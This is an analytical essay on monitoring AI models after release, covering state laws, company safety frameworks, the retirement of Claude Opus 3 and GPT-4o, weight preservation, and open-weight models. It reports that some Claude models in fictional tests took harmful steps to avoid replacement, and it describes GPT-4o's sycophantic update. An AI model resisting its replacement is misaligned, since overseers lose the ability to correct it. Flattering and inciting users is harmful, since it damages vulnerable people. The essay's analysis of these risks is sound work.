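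In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature noted that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

A company that stops training models could also argue that it no longer has duties in Illinois for the models it still sells, because Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who *trains* a frontier model. California and New York include anyone who *has trained* one or started to. A buyer that acquires a model's weights without training anything might fall outside the definition in all three states. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but only from large frontier developers.

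None of a developer's duties end when a competitor releases a better model. The laws exclude risks from information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss its model's advice on weapons by pointing to a downloadable model that gives the same advice.

### Why an unchanged model needs reassessment

People keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so an old test result may understate what the same model can do now. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found gains from scaffolding, though these were in harmless social reasoning.

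In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much an attacker with little money could improve an AI agent's hacking skills. They measured performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The attacker could let the agent make repeated attempts, allow more steps in each one, refine the prompts, have the agent revise its own workflow, or train the model further on its own successful solutions. Eight hours of computing time on an H100, a high-end AI chip, was enough to improve the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point, without outside help.

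That figure is a relative gain, so a success rate of 50% would have become about 70%. Some of the methods amount to trying harder, and puzzles are easier than attacks on defended networks. Further training is the only method that changes the weights, and users of a hosted model can do it only if the provider allows it.

Developers' own tests can also miss abilities that ordinary methods would reveal. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the published history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, including prompting the model to reason step by step and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). The company considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models' abilities to be low.

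### The 2023 proposal for a check every three months

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that developers regularly repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment on deployed models, for example every three months, taking account of new techniques for enhancing them. Developers would also repeat it before any large update, and promptly tighten safeguards if a model moved into a higher risk category. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers.

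In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 97% agreed that AI companies should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a rule for ending monitoring in uncertain cases. If an assessment found no severe risk but left notable doubt, the developer would monitor the model with particular care. After a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the "no severe risk" category and need no further restrictions under the frontier rules.

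The proposal combines a fixed period with a condition, which makes it harder to abuse than either alone. But a year without reported problems is reassuring only if people were looking for them, and a technique that emerges in month 14 would come after the model had been cleared. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for ways to update a model's classification when new information appears, though someone would still have to notice that information.

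### What developers promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, comes closest to the 2023 proposal. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Older models therefore stay in the reports for as long as they remain publicly available. For each model, Anthropic documents its evidence about capabilities and behaviour, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk.

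The policy does not explicitly require new tests of an old model for each report, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. This is reasonable when a newer model is more capable and has the same safeguards, because a strong argument that the newer model is safe should also cover the older one. That argument applies less well if the older model has a different weakness or less protection.

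Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or if an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new way of eliciting dangerous abilities from an existing model does not trigger this requirement. If someone published such a method the day after a report's cut-off date, scheduled reports might not cover it for about seven months, although Anthropic can choose to include information from after the cut-off.

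OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, ties assessments to events instead of a calendar. It calls for assessing each new frontier model before external release. It also calls for reassessing an existing model if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, so that the earlier analysis no longer reasonably applies. Better elicitation by outsiders does not itself trigger reassessment, though OpenAI aims to test models with the best scaffolds available at the time.

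The framework can have an effect before release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also ties assessments mainly to events. The company assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Assessments continue until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one, so it may stop assessing an older model while people still use it.

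| | Regular reassessment | What triggers another | Older models | Who can change the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model | Included while publicly deployed | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | No fixed interval | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment or an unexpectedly large gain from an update | Reassessed if the company changes them or their deployment significantly | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
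| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval | A new model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities | Included until retirement or the release of a more capable model | The company |

All three companies have signed the EU Code, so they must also update their reports on their most capable models every six months, subject to the Code's exceptions. Three months was once a common interval. Anthropic used it in its first policy, and Google DeepMind aimed in its first framework, from May 2024, to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality elicitation. A company could instead have run a light check every three months, as the 2023 proposal recommended, and a more time-consuming full evaluation twice a year.

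### How firm the promises are

A developer can rewrite its framework without a regulator's approval. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, most of them with limited changes, but the February rewrite was more substantial. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguards already in place. The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports, so coverage of released models improved while other commitments weakened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that people had based important decisions on.

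OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

State law makes some of these promises enforceable by penalizing large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. But the companies decide which document is legally enforceable. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that applies parts of its approach to California's law and the EU Code, while its *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that OpenAI (2026) says go beyond current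 legal requirements. A state may therefore find it hard to enforce a promise to reassess old models if the promise appears only in the voluntary document.

Even a commitment in the framework that the law requires binds a company only until it publishes a revised framework. A large developer could remove a commitment to retest its older models, publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and still comply with all three laws.

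## When a company retires a model: Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o

Most of the monitoring duties in EU rules and promises in company frameworks end when the developer retires a hosted model, on a date it chooses. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT about five weeks later. Some people could still use each model afterwards, and people kept filing new lawsuits over GPT-4o.

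### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, told developers on 30 June 2025 that it would retire the model, and did so on 5 January 2026. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a post-deployment report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its development, its use and any preferences it has for future models. Anthropic records those preferences but does not commit to acting on them.

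Some of Anthropic's reasons are practical: users lose a model they value, and researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. Another concerns safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful steps to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes a less drastic form of retirement will make this rarer. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have morally relevant interests that retirement affects. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about retirement were mostly neutral and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

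The post-deployment report could serve as a final account of a model's deployment, since it will include Anthropic's own analysis of that period. But Anthropic has promised to preserve the report and has not committed to publishing it or to covering incidents or misuse in it. The company also writes the report around the time it announces a retirement, too early to include harm discovered later.

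With Opus 3, Anthropic went beyond these commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still choose the model, and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic also started a newsletter for the model's essays, because the model's interview answers had expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users. The company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review but not edit. It has not promised similar treatment for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

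Opus 3 does not fit the definition of "retired" in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Under that definition, a retired model is no longer available and requests to it fail. The EU Code ties the end of monitoring to availability on the market, so if the Code applies to Opus 3, calling the model retired would not by itself end the duty to monitor it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, so they should include Opus 3 too.

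### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it became the default model in ChatGPT. In the first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. They watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. At the time, 500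 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Testing before release had failed to stop the sycophantic update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later concluded that several changes had combined to weaken the training signal that had limited flattery. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

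OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and could replace it for everyone at once. The problem was also easy to notice because the model's manner changed abruptly. A harm that builds up over months of conversation would not cause a sudden change in the data. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its training, which had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

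### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after protests. On 29 January 2026 it announced a second removal, for 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that free users could not select the model and that the system kept switching others to GPT-5. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, officials gave a further reason in internal meetings, which was that the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

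The dates in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, *Deprecations* and current list of shutdowns show a staged withdrawal of GPT-4o.

| Shutdown date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most users |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that followed ChatGPT's |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o inside customised assistants in business and education accounts |
| 23 October 2026 | The first API version, from May 2024 |
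| 14 January 2027 | The last two API versions, from August and November 2024 |

If OpenAI withdrew the model partly because it was dangerous, its decision to leave the API open for another 11 months needs explaining. The alleged harms mostly involve long personal conversations in ChatGPT, which may be a reason to withdraw it there first, but developers can also use the API to build companion apps.

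The EU's rules may never apply to this withdrawal, because the last GPT-4o versions are due to shut down more than six months before the August 2027 deadline for older models to comply.

### Users who wanted the model back

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted access to the model. Fewer than 4% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

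These figures describe people who joined a campaign, so they cannot show how common such attachment was among GPT-4o's users. GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted the posts, and Wu had not finished checking its sorting against human judgement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the August 2025 protests, quotes users who compared losing the model to losing a friend. One had named the chatbot and believed that the character could not exist on any other model. Others credited the model with easing anxiety or depression.

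The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. An October 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition. Campaigners had first asked OpenAI to restore the model, then to publish its weights, and then only to promise not to delete them. According to the outlet, OpenAI had not responded.

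One critic, quoted by VentureBeat under the name Terre, argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. But people would also campaign for a model that had really helped them. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to follow former users and see whether they did better or worse without the model, which conversation logs cannot show.

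*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) described people making their own replacements before the shutdown. OpenAI may have little or no view of how people use these versions.

### How long hosted models stay in service

The companies' lists make it possible to estimate a typical service life. Service life in the table starts on the date in each model's API name, which can differ slightly from its release date.

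| Model in the API | Date in name | Shutdown | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months | 184 days |
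| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | November 2024 | January 2027 | 26 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |

Anthropic has retired 11 models with names dated 2024 or later, and their median time in service was 14 months. Google Cloud lists a similar period for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in June 2025 and planned to keep until at least October 2026.

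Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and its notices since December 2025 have run for 60 to 62 days. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, with shorter notice allowed for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o versions, and its list includes no reason. ChatGPT users got only 15 days' notice.

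A monitoring duty that ends at retirement would therefore usually last one to two and a half years. Developers set that period for commercial reasons, such as the cost of serving old models, which have little to do with how long a harm takes to appear. A company that replaced its models faster would monitor each one for less time.

Evidence becomes scarcer even before the shutdown, as people stop using the model. To Vima's article estimates that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. If a model causes a particular harm in one user out of 100,000, there would be 5,000 cases among 500 million users but only three among 300,000. The remaining users are also unusual because they deliberately chose an old model, so their experience may reveal little about everyone who used it earlier.

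### What continues after retirement

Once a company closes every public route to a hosted model, public conversations with it stop, and so do most of the logs, ratings and complaints that monitoring relies on. Closing every route can take some time. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services, which sell access to Claude models, set their own retirement dates. Some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity from OpenAI after a model's official shutdown. A company's staff can also keep running a model that the company no longer sells.

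When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so developers have to choose a replacement and have a reason to test it. OpenAI automatically moved existing ChatGPT conversations and customised assistants to newer models, so a user who had confided in GPT-4o for a year could continue the same conversation with a different model. If that user later came to harm, investigators would have trouble working out which model had contributed.

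Lawsuits over harm from a model can come months after the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Four of the people concerned had died by suicide. In another case, brought in April 2026 after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT, a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used the model to write false clinical-style reports about her and had sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). In June, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleged that the model's design caused another death.

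The complaints are allegations and do not establish that GPT-4o caused the harm. But complaints like these can provide evidence after a model is retired. In the April case, the alleged victim was not the user. OpenAI's logs might contain the user's requests for the reports, but they would not show whom he sent the reports to or what damage they did.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

Stored weights help in investigating such cases, because an investigator could run the model again and see how often it gives a particular kind of answer. Reconstructing a specific conversation would be harder, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly, altered its system prompt during the April episode, and found that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. An investigator would need the weights of the right version, along with the prompt and memories used at the time, and the answer could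 still vary from one run to the next.

Outsiders already cannot test the version of GPT-4o that most people used in 2025. Wu points out that OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of it through the API. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024, before the sycophantic update, and it too is due to shut down in January 2027. After that, outsiders could test GPT-4o only if OpenAI had kept the weights and was willing, or legally required, to provide access.

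OpenAI has made no public commitment about GPT-4o like Anthropic's. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes chief executive Sam Altman saying in May 2025 that the company would keep the weights of an earlier model, GPT-4, on "a special hard drive" for historians. A developer later asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, whether the company stores or deletes the weights of retired models. The developer wanted only disclosure, which would require very little of OpenAI.

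The main argument for deleting a retired model's weights is security. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic discovers, some time after release, that a model is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help build biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights, and that it should not have made the promise if such a situation is plausible.

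Haggstrom also rejects the argument that companies should preserve weights so that models have less reason to resist shutdown. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI, it should not have deployed that AI. He takes more seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own, and thinks it justifies some precaution. That is a reason to keep the weights even if nobody uses them, since deleting them would rule out ever running the model again, but it is hard to judge how much this reason should count while the moral status of models is so uncertain.

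For most retired models, the case for keeping the weights looks stronger than the case for deleting them. The weights become less useful to a thief as downloadable models catch up, but they can remain useful to investigators for as long as people keep making claims of harm. A company can also reduce the danger by storing them offline, although the EU Code's security duties generally continue until it deletes or publishes them. The case Haggstrom describes is different because the weights themselves could enable a catastrophe. A reader of his essay suggested studying such a model in an offline, high-security facility for a limited period and then deleting it. Anthropic's commitment to keep weights has no exception for such models.

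Publishing the weights would be a much bigger step than storing them, because OpenAI could not monitor or withdraw copies that people had downloaded. In July 2026, according to 量子位, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release a March 2025 version of GPT-4o under an open licence. The coalition argued that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated the model's cybersecurity, biological and autonomy risks as low. But the lawsuits mostly concern emotional manipulation and delusion, which those ratings did not cover.

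Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic failed, the weights could be among its most valuable assets, and the commitment does not specify who would then hold them or pay to keep them secure.

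## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Publishing GPT-4o's weights, as campaigners asked, would have put it in the same position as gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download on 5 August 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b*, the model has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion at a time. OpenAI reported that it nearly matched the company's hosted model o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-120b lets people alter the model, build products on it and pass on copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, explains how to run it on consumer hardware.

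GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a stronger and more recent example. Z.ai launched it in August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. In October it was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

### Why a developer cannot recall a copy

A downloaded model can run on the user's own machine without contacting the developer. For private copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore gets no conversation logs and has no accounts to suspend.

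The developer cannot repair the copies either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's quick reversal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. If OpenAI released a corrected version, users would have to hear about it, download it and replace the old one, and anyone who had trained a specialised version would have to train it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that flaws in a popular model can spread through many products built on it, with no guarantee that the makers of those products will adopt a fix. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself.

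Withdrawing a model removes only the developer's own copies from the internet. Users often convert models into compact formats that run on ordinary computers, and then share the results. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into one such format. The Qwen team published 54 of them. If the team deleted all 54, more than 99.8% of the conversions would remain and keep working, however the law defines retirement.

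Safeguards are also weaker in a downloaded model. A company that hosts a model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, but someone running a private copy can leave them out. Further training can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. One skilled team can do this and share the altered model with everyone else. NIST (2026) found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, potentially more resistant than other Chinese open models to prompts designed to get round its refusals, but noted that people who run their own copy can still circumvent the safeguards.

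The most durable protection is applied before release. Tse and colleagues favour leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because further training cannot easily give a model knowledge it never had. A user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

Permanence also has advantages. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open-weight models and uses them in its own safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says one benefit of these models is that providers cannot change or withdraw them. A hospital that builds a tool on gpt-oss-120b, for example, can choose when to replace the model instead of having to follow its developer's schedule.

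### What download counts reveal

Download counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can overstate or understate use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, including requests from automated systems and repeat requests from the same user. A test server that downloads a model every night could add 365 downloads in a year. Xataka reports in *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* that the finance company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, which might have required only one download.

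Download totals from different sources are also hard to reconcile. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which published weekly download data for 851,000 models, covers 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The AI Wire gives 1.55 billion for a single small model in seven months of 2026. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites more than 10 billion for Chinese language models alone. Growth is unlikely to explain differences this large, so the sources probably count downloads differently.

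Comparisons within one source are safer, and they suggest that open models stay in use for a long time. The AI Wire reports that of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. The hosted Claude models that Anthropic has retired were in service for a median of 14 months.

However, the long-lived models are mostly small. The one with 1.55 billion downloads, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare them, and would be of little use to an attacker. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, while those above 100 billion, such as gpt-oss-120b, account for 1%. General language models have a shorter record. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. Powerful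 open models are too new for anyone to know whether people will still run them after four years. The long use of small models suggests that once a model is part of working software, the software's owners have little reason to replace it.

Downloads are also highly concentrated, which would help anyone trying to monitor them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. But someone who followed only those 200 could easily miss a version that a small group had altered to cause harm.

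### Tracing copies and their outputs

Hosting sites can track modified versions of a model if uploaders name the original. The AI Wire counts 151,448 versions derived from Qwen models on Hugging Face. When an uploader hides the origin, researchers can sometimes infer it from the weights, because ordinary further training leaves many traces of the original weights.

Casper and colleagues consider this promising but not yet practical for a whole site. Mapping Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and people may upload thousands of new models in a day. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model would need far fewer comparisons, since it could check each upload against one original. But the methods are still unreliable for models that blend several parents, and for distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers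 instead of copying its weights. They also can't find versions that people never upload.

Marks in a model's output can help to identify the model. A hosting company can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text its model writes. If the pattern depends on the program that runs the model, a user with a private copy can switch it off. Developers can instead train a mark into the weights, or teach the model an unusual response to a secret prompt, which works like a fingerprint. These marks are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes, such as compressing the model, training it further or merging it with another, made watermarks undetectable.

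A developer also has to add its mark before publishing the weights, since nobody can add one to copies already in circulation. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, including gpt-oss, and found no mention of marks or other tracing methods. Some developers may have used such methods without disclosing them.

### Signs of misuse from elsewhere

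A developer that cannot see how people use its open model may still see how they use a similar model it hosts. Z.ai sells access to its GLM models, so it can check its logs for the kinds of misuse people attempt. Tse and colleagues recommend combining such evidence with technical checks on modified versions that other companies host publicly.

This method probably works best for careless misuse. Someone planning a serious crime has a good reason to run a private copy, because nobody logs its use. If a hosted service received no requests about biological weapons, that would be weak evidence that owners of private copies weren't making them.

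Incident reports can reveal harm that does not appear in any log. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They draw partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online and did not need the developers' logs. Tse and colleagues want developers and others to share early warnings and coordinate their responses to incidents.

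It is hard to connect an incident to a particular model. After a cyberattack, the victim may have the malicious code but no way of knowing which model helped to write it, or whether any did. The company behind a hosted model can search its logs for the code, but if the model is open-weight, the evidence may exist only on the attacker's computer. Incident reports can therefore show that a type of harm is growing without showing whether gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3 or some other model is responsible.

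### Testing the published weights again

Open-weight models have an advantage in repeated testing. Anyone with enough computing power can test the original gpt-oss-120b in 2030, using whatever elicitation methods exist by then, whereas testing a retired hosted model depends on its developer.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had the model attack simulated company networks, one of which required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the networks, it did about as well as one from just under seven months earlier.

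The computing cost is modest. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at Z.ai's prices, so ten runs would cost about $460. Skilled staff would cost far more, especially if they tried to improve the model's performance. AISI did not try to improve performance and thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. Of the ten language models that Casper and colleagues reviewed, only gpt-oss came with such a test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models were within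 five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. If someone repeated the work in 2028 with better methods, comparing the new results with these would show how much the risk from the same weights had grown.

Testing every altered version would be impossible, but it may not be necessary. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes evaluating specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. A yearly check could then test hacking and biology capabilities in the original weights and in one version that testers had altered as a capable attacker might. This would show what people could do with the model, but not how they are using it.

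### How far open models trail closed ones

The need for such checks depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI (2026), a NIST centre, put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar.

| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Gap |
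|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

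In AISI's tests, the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models narrowed from the six to ten months measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will soon match the sharp jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Developers keep releasing newer open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and CAISI found that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but CafeF wrote soon afterwards in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* that it had seen no independent tests of that model.

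All these gaps are shorter than the typical service life of a hosted model, so by the time a company retires one, people can probably download an open-weight model that is about as capable.

### Added risk and absolute risk

A better open model also makes an older one less important to an attacker. Researchers call the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do its marginal risk, or added risk. Suppose H(S) is the harm to expect in a year when people can use the set of models S. The added risk of a model m is then

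H(S) − H(S without m)

If the set contains a newer model that does everything m does, at least as well and as cheaply, removing m changes almost nothing, so m's added risk is close to zero.

This argument has a sound basis, because an attacker who can choose freely will use the best tool available, and testers with limited time should concentrate on the models that change what attackers can do. It can apply even on the day of release. In the biology tests that Zhang summarises, other leading open-weight models performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, although OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add some biological capability.

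A model's added risk can fall to zero while the harm continues. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would happen twice a year if no capable open model existed, and five times a year if one did. A second, equally capable model leaves the number at five. Removing only one of them would then make no difference, so each has an added risk of zero, yet together they account for three attacks a year. If a developer's monitoring duty ended when its model's added risk reached zero, both developers could stop monitoring at the same time. Tse and colleagues describe a related problem, in which each new release increases risk by an amount that seems acceptable but the total keeps growing.

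An older model can also still do harm as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, so the model did not have to discover the flaws itself. As long as companies publish fixes before users install them, an unchanged copy of GLM-5.3 will have new targets.

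Some users may also keep an older model because they can't run the newer one. CafeF reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards. Someone with a single powerful computer might still choose gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the best hosted models within a year, so a replacement of similar size usually arrives later.

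The added-risk argument is weakest for accidents. If a clinic's software gives wrong advice because of a flaw in gpt-oss-120b, the existence of GLM-5.3 does not help the clinic unless someone replaces the model in that software. The number of people exposed depends on how many products still contain the old model, and the owners of those products may not know that a better one exists.

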